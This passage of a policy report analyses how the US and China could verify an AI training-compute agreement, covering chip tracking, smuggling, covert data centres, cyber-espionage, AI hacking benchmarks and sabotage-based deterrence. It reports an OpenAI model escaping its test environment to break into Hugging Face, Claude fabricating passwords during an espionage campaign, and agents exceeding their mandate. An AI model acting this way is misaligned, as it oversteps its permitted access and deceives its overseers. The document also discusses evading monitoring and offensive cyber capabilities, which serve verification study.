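where yield is the share that work. Foreign companies' sales of chipmaking machines put a rough limit on the number of wafers, but yield is a closely guarded secret. Suppose a factory processes 2,000 wafers a month with 60 chips on each, and analysts know only that the yield is between 30% and 50%. Its annual output could then be anything from 432,000 to 720,000 chips. The difference is almost ten times the 30,000 needed for a three-month run. American analysts were in a similar position during the missile gap, when they had to guess what one or two Soviet factories were producing.

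Little public information is available to narrow the range. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, tells readers to pay special attention to its discussion of Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC because so much of the information had previously been private.

Construction plans offer a partial check on the total. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identified more than 750 exaflops of projected computing capacity in China, well above official targets. An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second, so this would equal the peak speed of about 750,000 H100s. But projected capacity includes data centres that may never open, and it doesn't show how many chips the open ones have received.

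Beijing would have a different problem in counting American chips. It could estimate Nvidia's total sales from the company's public accounts, but it has no right to see the list of customers. Some American companies, notably Google, also design chips largely for their own data centres, so there may be no sale to find. Satellites and sales registers both favour the United States at present, because China uses less efficient chips and American companies are the ones selling chips.

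### How many chips slip through

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the smuggling since then gives some idea of how well it can track them. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites independent reports by six news outlets, which added up to tens or hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. The uncertainty about 2024 alone is larger than the whole hidden stock of 30,000 chips in the example.

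More recent reports, including Ferreira's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (2026), describe a trade worth billions of dollars. The commentary *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At $50,000 each, that is 200,000 chips, the same number a 10% error would conceal. The conversion is rough because newer chips cost more and are more powerful.

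Public records document far fewer chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, draws on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, often inside much larger contracts and through companies without the usual credentials. It also found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. If the shipped chips cost $50,000 each, the purchases and shipments together come to a little over 300 chips. As Kondi says, the findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

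The same investigation shows how hard it can be to decide which country a chip belongs to. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, enough for about 90,000 chips at the smuggler's price. The company's ultimate owners may have ties to China, but that doesn't establish where the hardware went. An analyst could therefore be wrong by about 90,000 chips either by assigning them to China or by leaving them out.

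These methods are also slow. Kondi published in September 2026, roughly 8 to 14 months after the university purchases. In that time, a violator with 30,000 chips could have finished the forbidden run two to four times. Intelligence agencies may well be faster, since they can intercept messages between smugglers instead of waiting for paperwork.

Much of the public evidence exists only because Chinese buyers published it. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of procurement documents from the Chinese armed forces, which show them acquiring advanced American chips. Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026) also relies on purchase records. If Beijing were breaking an agreement, it would presumably tell buyers to stop posting their contracts online.

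A government would also be better at this than most smugglers. According to *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia* (Ilie, 2026), China's spy agency is already running a secret campaign to help Chinese companies obtain advanced chips. On the other hand, tracking would probably work better under an agreement than it does under export controls. Washington would have more reason to fund it and could ask Beijing to explain a suspicious shipment, whereas now it can only try to stop the next one.

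Researchers can sometimes tell from a finished model what hardware was used to make it. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in Chinese models. Such evidence could show that a count had missed some chips, but only after someone had trained a model on them and let outsiders examine it. It would not show whether the chips were in China.

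### Chips that never enter China

A Chinese company can use chips abroad over the internet instead of smuggling them in. *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, warned that cloud computing increased the danger of advanced computing power leaking into China from abroad. Moonshot, for example, used Nvidia chips in Thailand to train Kimi K3.

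Monitors therefore need to measure the computing power a state can use, wherever the chips are. That requires knowing who rents chips in other countries, but a cloud provider may not know who its customer is acting for. A violator can also rent from several providers under different names, just as it can split a run between its own sites.

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tried to close this gap. Its new rule requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to this computing power entirely. That suggests Moonshot did a large share of its computing on rented chips.

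The rule could help with verification even though its purpose is to restrict China. Companies that apply for a licence must disclose some information about their chips and customers, which gives Washington records it would otherwise have to get through spying. But the records would be least complete for customers who most wanted to hide. If the rule works, it will also encourage Chinese developers to use Chinese chips, which Washington knows much less about.

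### The covert project in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, contains the most detailed public estimate of how much computing power a state could hide. It recommends a policy called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others wrote it.

Under Plan A, both governments order chip companies to ship only to licensed customers, and send auditors to the factories to make sure they do. They trace existing chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. The chips then go to data centres that both countries can monitor. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by someone who wrote part of the scenario, puts the share of existing chips tracked at 98.5%, and later puts the share of China's chips tracked at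 98.5% or more.

Those are different claims. The scenario's estimate, with 80% confidence, is that China could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the *world's* AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 98.5% figure leaves 1.5% untracked, which is close to the pessimistic end of that range. If China had a tenth of the world's computing power, 1.4% of the world total would be 14% of China's, and the United States would have tracked only 86% of Chinese capacity.

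The estimate assumes that China diverts chips competently, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. The assumption about the United States is a strong one. The one-year head start may make hidden chips seem easier to count than they would be, because a government that expected negotiations could start earlier. The scenario also considers a Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam, which would have its own electricity and plenty of cooling water.

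The median estimate is a hidden stock equal to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that the United States finds it. That is 50 times the 30,000 chips in the example here, partly because the world is likely to have far more chips by 2029. A stock that size could perform 10^26 operations in about two days. Plan A's tracking would fail by the standard of the example agreement.

Plan A can tolerate this because the covert project's strength is judged relative to everyone else's. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo thinks that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. *Introducing Plan A* says the hidden 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself by doing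 AI research, and give its owner a decisive advantage.

A rough calculation shows where a figure like that could come from. In *Plan A*, a post about further research, Larsen (2026) gives the team's best guess that an intelligence explosion goes about six times slower with a tenth of the computing power (80% interval: 3.5 to 8 times). If the same factor applies to each further tenfold cut, a project with 1.5% of the computing power goes about 26 times slower, with a range of 10 to 44. An explosion that would take a year with all the world's chips would then take the covert project 10 to 44 years.

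The range is wide, and the calculation extrapolates from a guess about one tenfold reduction to almost two tenfold reductions. Larsen says team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Most of the uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. Plan A also makes AI research public, so a covert project could copy every published improvement.

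Plan A's tracking also depends on Chinese cooperation at the factories and on auditors who confirm what is in the declared data centres. A state that relied only on its own intelligence should expect to lose track of a larger share of the chips, perhaps a much larger one for chips that China made itself.

### Why the count gets harder

CNAS reports that only two of the models it counted as developed exclusively in China by 2025 had used Chinese chips for training. As long as that was the case, the United States could learn a lot about Chinese AI from its own companies' chip sales. It can learn less from those sales as Chinese chips replace American ones.

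Suppose China has two million chips, 1.6 million foreign and 400,000 Chinese, and American analysts can count the foreign ones to within 3% and the Chinese ones to within 30%. The errors are 48,000 and 120,000, or about 129,000 combined if they are independent. If the mix changes to a million of each, the combined error rises to about 301,000, even though the total is still two million.

Counting chips at known sites doesn't settle how many are hidden. At Horinger, for example, Cottier and Bye inferred the number of chips in the buildings partly from estimates of Huawei's sales. Analysts who subtracted that number from the same sales estimates to see how many chips were missing would partly be checking the estimates against themselves.

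Better training methods cause a separate problem, because they reduce the number of chips a violator needs to hide. IFP's figure of at least a tenfold improvement in training efficiency a year may be too high, so the table also includes a threefold rate. It shows how many H100s a violator would need for a 96-day training run that reaches a capability now requiring 10^26 operations, and what share of two million chips that is.

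| Annual improvement | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 30,000 (1.5%) | 10,000 (0.5%) | 3,300 (0.17%) | 1,100 (0.06%) |
| Tenfold | 30,000 (1.5%) | 3,000 (0.15%) | 300 (0.015%) | 30 (0.0015%) |

No plausible register of chips will be accurate to 0.015% in a country that keeps buying, moving and scrapping them. Lowering the legal threshold each year to keep pace would not make the missing chips easier to find.

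This matters more if a capability stays dangerous after declared models have surpassed it. A secret model that would be alarming today may be unremarkable in two years, when the declared ones are far ahead and defenders have had time to use them. For other abilities, such as helping someone design a biological weapon, lagging behind the best models does little to reduce the danger.

*AI 2040* proposes slowing the problem by having most progress come from larger training runs instead of better algorithms. Hidden chips would then become a smaller share of the world's computing power as the declared data centres grow. But Larsen cites Tom Davidson's criticism that the extra chips are "dry tinder", which companies could quickly redirect to an intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed. Larsen thinks a deal that mainly limited computing power could avoid this and would be easier to enforce.

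Neither version can last indefinitely. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that two states that distrust each other can no longer make a verifiable deal once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. It expects this to become pressing within a few decades. With tenfold annual improvement, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would become trainable on such hardware much sooner.

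## What cyber-espionage and human sources can establish

Satellites and chip records can show that a state has enough computing power to break the example agreement, but not whether it has done so. To learn what the chips are doing, a foreign government has to intercept messages, break into computers or talk to people who know.

Inside information can also show how capable unreleased models are. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. It gave the model only to trusted defenders (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Chinese analysts therefore have no legal way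 to test it, while American analysts can download and freely test Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model. But neither government can openly test the models that the other country's companies keep private.

Leaders' intentions are harder still to learn from outside. In the early 1980s Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, reported that Soviet leaders genuinely feared a surprise nuclear attack. Many Western officials had taken such talk for propaganda, and satellite images could not have shown they were wrong. Similarly, the only evidence that a half-built data centre is meant for a forbidden training run may be a memo.

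### What each kind of source could prove

Interception captures communications between sender and receiver. Intrusion means entering a computer network and reading the data stored there. A recruited source is an insider who secretly works for a foreign government, and a whistleblower is an insider who decides to report wrongdoing.

| Source | Best evidence of a run above 10^26 operations | Main gap |
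|---|---|---|
| Interception | Officials discuss the run, or several sites exchange data in step for weeks | Encryption hides the contents |
| Intrusion | Logs of how many chips a job used, and for how long | Covers only the networks that spies have entered |
| Recruited source | Where the project is, who ordered it and why | The source may be mistaken or lying |
| Whistleblower | Documents and public testimony | Nobody can arrange for one to appear |

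Only intrusion could directly measure what the agreement limits. If a log showed that one job kept 40,000 Nvidia B200s busy for 29 days, an analyst could calculate that it had performed about 10^26 operations. Logs could also show that jobs at 20 small sites belonged to the same training run, which satellites can't show.

Human sources are better at revealing a site that nobody suspects. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear plant at Dimona, gave photographs of its interior to a British newspaper in 1986. Foreign governments had long suspected that Israel had nuclear weapons, but Vanunu's evidence led outside experts to conclude that it had far more than they had thought.

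Whistleblowers would probably help Beijing more than Washington. Employees of American AI companies talk to reporters and sign public letters, as more than a thousand did in July 2026. A California law protects those who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover any documents or data related to national security. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret training run to foreigners would risk a very long prison sentence.

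Inside information is most useful once other evidence has produced a short list. In the earlier example, each of the eleven or so buildings that satellite analysts flagged had roughly a one-in-twelve chance of being the secret data centre. Suppose spies look for a further sign, such as an order for AI servers, and have a 50% chance of finding it at the real site and a 2% chance at any other. A building where they find it has about a 69% chance of being the secret data centre. That is too low for a public accusation, but high enough to justify asking the other government pointed questions.

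### What spies have reached so far

American and Chinese spies are both publicly known to have hacked organisations that matter for AI. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed in 2014 that the agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, which now makes China's leading AI chips. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, whose department runs the controls on chip exports.

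Spies and thieves have also taken information from AI companies. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for China. Ding had spent about a year copying files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs large clusters of them. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied employees' discussions of new technology, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI thought the hacker was a private individual.

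As far as the public knows, none of these cases involved measuring a training run. They suggest that a determined state could learn a lot about an AI company's technology and plans, but they are weaker evidence that it could find the right log within three months of a run's start. The reported successes also may not be typical.

AI has started to do some of the work of cyber-espionage. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls the first large-scale one conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. But Claude also made things up, at times reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as secret. A verifier that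 relied on such an agent could accuse a complying state on the basis of invented evidence.

More cases followed in 2026. In July, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services to the US government, describes what may be the same attack and says the suspects were Chinese.

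### How Chinese and American models compare

AI models have quickly become much better at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 gets about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an American model from November 2025. Opus 4.5 reached step 11 on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which UK AISI wrote with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By July 2026, the best American models averaged 28.5 steps.

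In August 2026 a new model from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.3, appeared to have caught up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models at finding known security flaws, but not at turning them into working attacks. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding such flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its lead over Fable 5 is about eleven tasks out of 1,507, and Z.ai ran the test on it only once. The company's own model page, *GLM-5.3*, shows it far behind on tests that require a working attack.

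| Test | Chinese model | US model | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws found | GLM-5.3: 84.5% | Fable 5: 83.8% | Z.ai |
| ExploitBench, score | GLM-5.3: 54.4 | Fable 5: 78.0 | Z.ai |
| ExploitGym, solved in six hours (of 869) | GLM-5.3: 130 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 293 | Z.ai |
| The Last Ones, average steps (of 32) | Kimi K3: 17 | Best US models: 28.5 | UK AISI and CAISI |

Most outside tests put the Chinese models about half a year behind. UK AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are now mostly Chinese, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model and put the gap at six to seven months. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three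 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

The newest comparison is UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in October, completed the full attack on one simulated network in three of ten attempts. Mythos 5, released in June, completed it in two. Neither could break into the institute's hardest network, but Martin reports that two newer OpenAI models had done so. UK AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

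These tests cover only models the testers could obtain. Either country's intelligence agencies may have better models, or may have trained ordinary ones for their own purposes.

### Whether a lead in AI is a lead in espionage

If a lead in AI gave the United States a similar lead in espionage, it might learn enough about Chinese data centres to do without inspectors. A lead of about half a year in AI models that can hack would certainly help, but other factors matter at least as much.

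A weaker model can partly compensate by trying more often. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. If attempts were independent and each had a 10% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of producing at least one success. Attempts are also cheap, since UK AISI put the cost of each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro at about $42. Against a real AI company, though, failed attempts could set off alarms. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and UK AISI warns that success on them doesn't necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

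How much spying reveals also depends on how well the target guards its secrets. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that China can spy on American AI more easily than the US can spy on Chinese AI, because security at American AI companies is lax and China's closed political system gives its counter-intelligence services far more freedom. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the US think tank IAPS, also predicts that China will track American AI closely and be good at it. The US, though ahead in AI, may therefore learn less about China's AI than China learns about American AI.

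Better hacking models also help defenders. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and these partners used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Z.ai says its models have found over 2,400. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws that became public in October 2026 and an accelerating effort to "patch the internet".

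Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, however, and publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes to attack six recent releases of Firefox before users received the updates. It needed about $1,000 of computing power.

For now, this probably favours spies, who need only one unfixed flaw. In the longer run it could favour the country whose companies fix their software fastest. If American AI companies used the best models to secure their networks, Beijing would find it harder to check whether they were complying with the example agreement, and would have more reason to insist on inspectors.

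### Losing access, and finding nothing

Spies and hackers can lose their access without warning, whereas satellites pass over on schedule. Between 2010 and 2012, China dismantled the CIA's network of sources in the country, killing or imprisoning 18 to 20 people, according to a 2017 report in The New York Times. The hackers who read Raimondo's email lost their access within weeks, after the State Department noticed something odd in its records.

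A software update can also shut out a spy the target has not detected. If an agency has a 15% chance each month of losing its way into a network, it has only a 14% chance of keeping it for a year. Having several ways in helps, but much less if one wave of fixes closes them all. Intelligence agencies must have lost some access in the 2026 waves of fixes, although they are unlikely to say how much.

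Failing to find a covert project is also weak evidence that none exists. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that China has a covert project, and its agencies would have a 60% chance of finding one if it existed. If they find nothing, the probability that China has one falls to about 4%. With a 20% chance of detection, it would fall only to about 8%. Good access to Moonshot or Z.ai would do little to improve the chance of detection, because a government hiding a project would probably put it somewhere else.

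The agencies also have to guess these detection rates. A government can test its satellite analysts on sites in its own territory, but it can't easily measure how often its spies miss a secret foreign project.

### False evidence, and true evidence nobody can publish

Human sources sometimes invent things. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons factories. The United States used his story to make its case for war at the United Nations, and he later admitted making it up.

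The inspected state can also plant false information. Arnold expects a country racing towards superintelligence to spread disinformation that makes it look less advanced than it is, perhaps using AI. Under the example agreement, a violator that suspected foreigners were reading its logs could edit them to show a run of 4 × 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. On B200s, the run in the false log would use about 22 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and the true run about 56. An analyst who also had the site's electricity records could spot the difference, but the violator could claim that the extra electricity was used to serve customers.

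Even when evidence is true, publishing it may destroy the source. After a bomb killed American soldiers in a West Berlin nightclub in 1986, President Reagan described intercepted Libyan messages on television to justify air strikes. Libya reportedly changed its codes afterward. A government that learned of a forbidden training run from an engineer inside the project would risk that person's life by revealing what it knew.

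Other governments might also not believe inside information. Anyone could compare a satellite photograph of the Krasnoyarsk radar with later ones, but a log is a text file, and the accused government would call it a forgery. Inside information is therefore more useful for deciding where to look, or for giving a private warning, than for persuading allies to impose sanctions.

### When monitoring looks like an attack

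A spy who can read a data centre's records may also be able to interfere with its work. The company that discovers the intrusion can't easily tell whether the spy wanted to check compliance or prepare sabotage, and the spy's government may want to keep both options open.

According to the leaked documents, the NSA's operation against Huawei was meant both to learn about the company's links with the Chinese military and to use its equipment to spy on other countries and, if the president ordered it, attack them. Stuxnet, the program used to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges, was discovered in 2010 and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. The sabotage reportedly began with software that only mapped the plant's control systems. If Iran had found the mapping software, it would have been right to treat it as preparation for an attack.

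AI agents make misunderstandings more likely. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was supposed to stay inside a test. An agent sent only to read a rival's logs might also go further than its government intended, and the rival would have little reason to believe it was an accident.

### Whether a treaty could protect spying

In Article XII of the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, such as satellites, but only if these were used "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Satellites met this condition because states had come to accept that they could pass over any country, but a spy plane in Soviet airspace did not meet it.

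The legal status of cyber-espionage is much less clear. No treaty generally forbids spying in peacetime, though nearly every country criminalises spying by foreigners. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international legal experts, concludes that cyber-espionage doesn't in itself violate international law but that the method used might. Governments disagree about which intrusions are unlawful. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no separate rule of sovereignty against intrusions that fall short of prohibited intervention. France said in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of its systems by a state might breach its sovereignty.

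AI companies pose an extra problem because most are private. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber-theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Reading a company's logs to check compliance would not break that promise, but the spies might also see trade secrets, and the company would have only the spying government's word about what it did with them.

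Even if hacking were clearly legal, a non-interference clause that covered it would require each country to leave flaws in its software that criminals and other governments could also exploit.

Narrower promises are more plausible. The two countries could agree not to forge records about computing power, just as the ABM Treaty banned deliberate concealment. They could also agree to protect whistleblowers. The physicist Joseph Rotblat argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require every country to give its citizens the legal right and duty to report violations. A similar clause for AI would be a small concession for the United States, where employees already speak fairly freely, but a much larger one for China, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether China was keeping the promise.

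The most likely arrangement is unwritten. Arnold notes that the Cold War rivals tacitly gave each other some leeway to spy, although botched missions still nearly caused dangerous escalation.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known proposal for keeping AI in check by espionage, a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The proposal goes well beyond tolerating espionage. It relies on spying to detect a dangerous AI project and on sabotage, or the threat of it, to stop one.

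The argument starts from what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. It might develop weapons that undermined nuclear deterrence, and its rivals could not trust it to hold back. It might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger its rivals too. Rivals would therefore want to stop the project before it succeeded, and they could, because large data centres are hard to hide and AI companies are hard to protect. Knowing this, states would avoid bidding for dominance.

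The response would escalate in steps, from espionage to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to tell each other in advance what they would respond to and how. They also propose inspections, so that states do not have to rely on espionage alone.

Arnold's main objection is that spies could miss a breakthrough or mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence. Arnold points to DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had reduced the computing power it needed. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly argues that governments would probably not recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

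Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but tying sabotage to intelligence reports makes false alarms more harmful. Suppose a government thinks that ignoring a real superintelligence project would be 19 times as harmful as attacking a harmless data centre. Attacking then has the lower expected harm whenever the chance that the project is real exceeds one in 20. Each building on the satellite analysts' short list had a one-in-twelve chance, so this government would attack all eleven or so, about ten of them harmless.

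Critics also argue that nobody would know when to act. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls the plan's red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could reliably stop a project. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney contrast this uncertainty with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is an unmistakable signal to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does draw a red line at AI research done entirely by AI. They add that deterrence can work without precise limits, since nobody has taken down the American power grid even though Washington has never said exactly how it would respond.

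Ambiguity makes verification harder, though it may help a government that wants to deter. Under the example agreement, analysts at least know they are looking for 10^26 operations. To find out whether AI is doing a rival's research by itself, they would need to know how much the human researchers still contribute. Only inside information could show that, and the researchers themselves might disagree about it.

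Timing is also disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja summarise David Abecassis's objection as being that self-improving AI could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. They reply that most projections put this at months to years, which would leave time for sabotage. The same inequality applies as before, with sabotage as the response. If detection takes two months and preparing the sabotage takes one, MAIM works against a project that needs a year but fails against one that needs ten weeks.

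The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and colleagues question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival sabotage it, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a state would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Even if they are right, the threat could delay a determined state without stopping it.

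MAIM also requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a regime based on threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and has the means to disrupt it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that protecting a project against a superpower's spies is implausible, at least for now. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if such protection became possible, covert sabotage would stop working and governments could threaten only missile strikes. Security improvements that protect model weights from theft would therefore make this kind of deterrence more dangerous.

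Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect states to rely only on espionage indefinitely. They want deterrence to begin with what each state can do on its own and to grow into a system of international verification that includes inspections of data centres. They think states won't hurry to accept inspectors without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would give them one.

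## Whether a large lead makes joint inspection unnecessary

Threatening sabotage is one way to manage without inspectors. Another is to be so far ahead that cheating hardly matters.

### The case for relying on a lead

Suppose the United States is two years ahead and stops building larger models. A Chinese project that breaks the agreement has to repeat two years of American work before it has anything the United States lacks. It needs chips, buildings and staff all that time, and the longer it runs, the more likely American analysts are to detect it through satellites, informants or customs records. Once they are confident of a violation, their government can impose sanctions or go back to building larger models. A country that is behind can't respond to a violation as easily.

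A lead also changes what counts as adequate verification. One secret training run of 10^26 operations violates the example agreement, and a patient violator could finish one with a few thousand chips. A leader whose models were trained with far more computing power could miss that run and be no worse off. It would only need to detect a project big enough to overtake it.

Scher and Thiergart accept in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an American lead might make even the agreement unnecessary, if strong export controls on chips preserved the lead and very strong cybersecurity protected the weights of American models. The United States could then control frontier AI through domestic regulation without worrying that somebody abroad would build it, "at least in the short term". They don't quantify the lead or the short term there.

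Others want to use a lead in much the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to work on safety. IFP wants a longer lead partly so that American companies can move computing power from automated AI research to safety research and commercial products. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks strategies by how much political will they need. Plan A uses strong international cooperation to gain about ten years for safety work. Plan B needs only the US government, which secures one to three years of lead time. Plan C needs only a leading AI company, which uses up its own lead of two to nine months.

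These are ways to manage without China's cooperation. They don't show that China would sign an agreement under which only the United States felt safe.

Restraint by domestic law would at least be practical. IFP thinks the US government may already be able to enforce limits on American companies without new technology, by threatening legal action. But a company that paused alone would lose its place almost at once. Hamamoto (2026) says in *What Is AI 2040?* that the gap between the leading AI companies in 2025 was about zero to two months, shorter than the three to nine months the AI Futures Project had forecast.

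### How long a lead lasts

The inequality given at the start compares the detection lag plus the response time with the breakout time. A lead offers a way to estimate the breakout time. Let L be the lead in months, and let s be the violator's speed, where 1 is the normal speed of progress at the frontier. If the leader holds still, the violator draws level after L/s months. The leader is therefore safe on intelligence alone if

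detection lag + response time < L/s.

This condition is a simplification made for this report and doesn't come from the literature. Suppose the leader needs 12 months to detect a covert project and six more to respond, for a total of 18. If the leader is eight months ahead, a violator moving at the normal frontier pace catches up in eight months, long before the leader has responded. At a quarter of that pace, the violator needs 32 months, so the leader is safe. With a 24-month lead, the leader has six months to spare even if the violator moves at full pace.

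The answer then depends on how fast a covert project can go. As a rough guide, Larsen's best guess is that an intelligence explosion runs about six times slower with a tenth of the computing power. If ordinary AI research slows down by the same amount, a covert project with a tenth of a leading developer's chips would need 48 months to make up an eight-month lead. Larsen's range for the slowdown gives 28 to 64 months, so even a modest lead is enough against a project like that.

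But a violator can also move faster than one would expect from its chips. Following is easier than leading, because the follower knows what is possible and can read or steal the leader's methods. And if AI takes over AI research, the normal pace of progress is no longer a useful guide. In Hamamoto's summary, *AI 2040* describes an unrestrained race in which software research runs at five times today's speed once AI can automate coding, and at 25 times within the same year. If overall progress sped up as much, a violator would make up a 24-month lead in under five months at the lower speed and in about one month at the higher. A covert project would have fewer chips and go more slowly than that. Still, a lead gives the least warning once AI is automating research, which is the stage that worries most of the people who want an agreement.

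The condition also assumes that the leader stops advancing, which the example agreement doesn't require. If the leader keeps advancing at speed g, the violator closes the gap at speed s − g, so it catches up after L/(s − g) months, or never if it is no faster than the leader. If the lead is eight months and the leader works at half speed, a violator at full speed takes 16 months to catch up instead of eight. A lead is therefore more useful under an agreement that lets work continue in the open than under a freeze.

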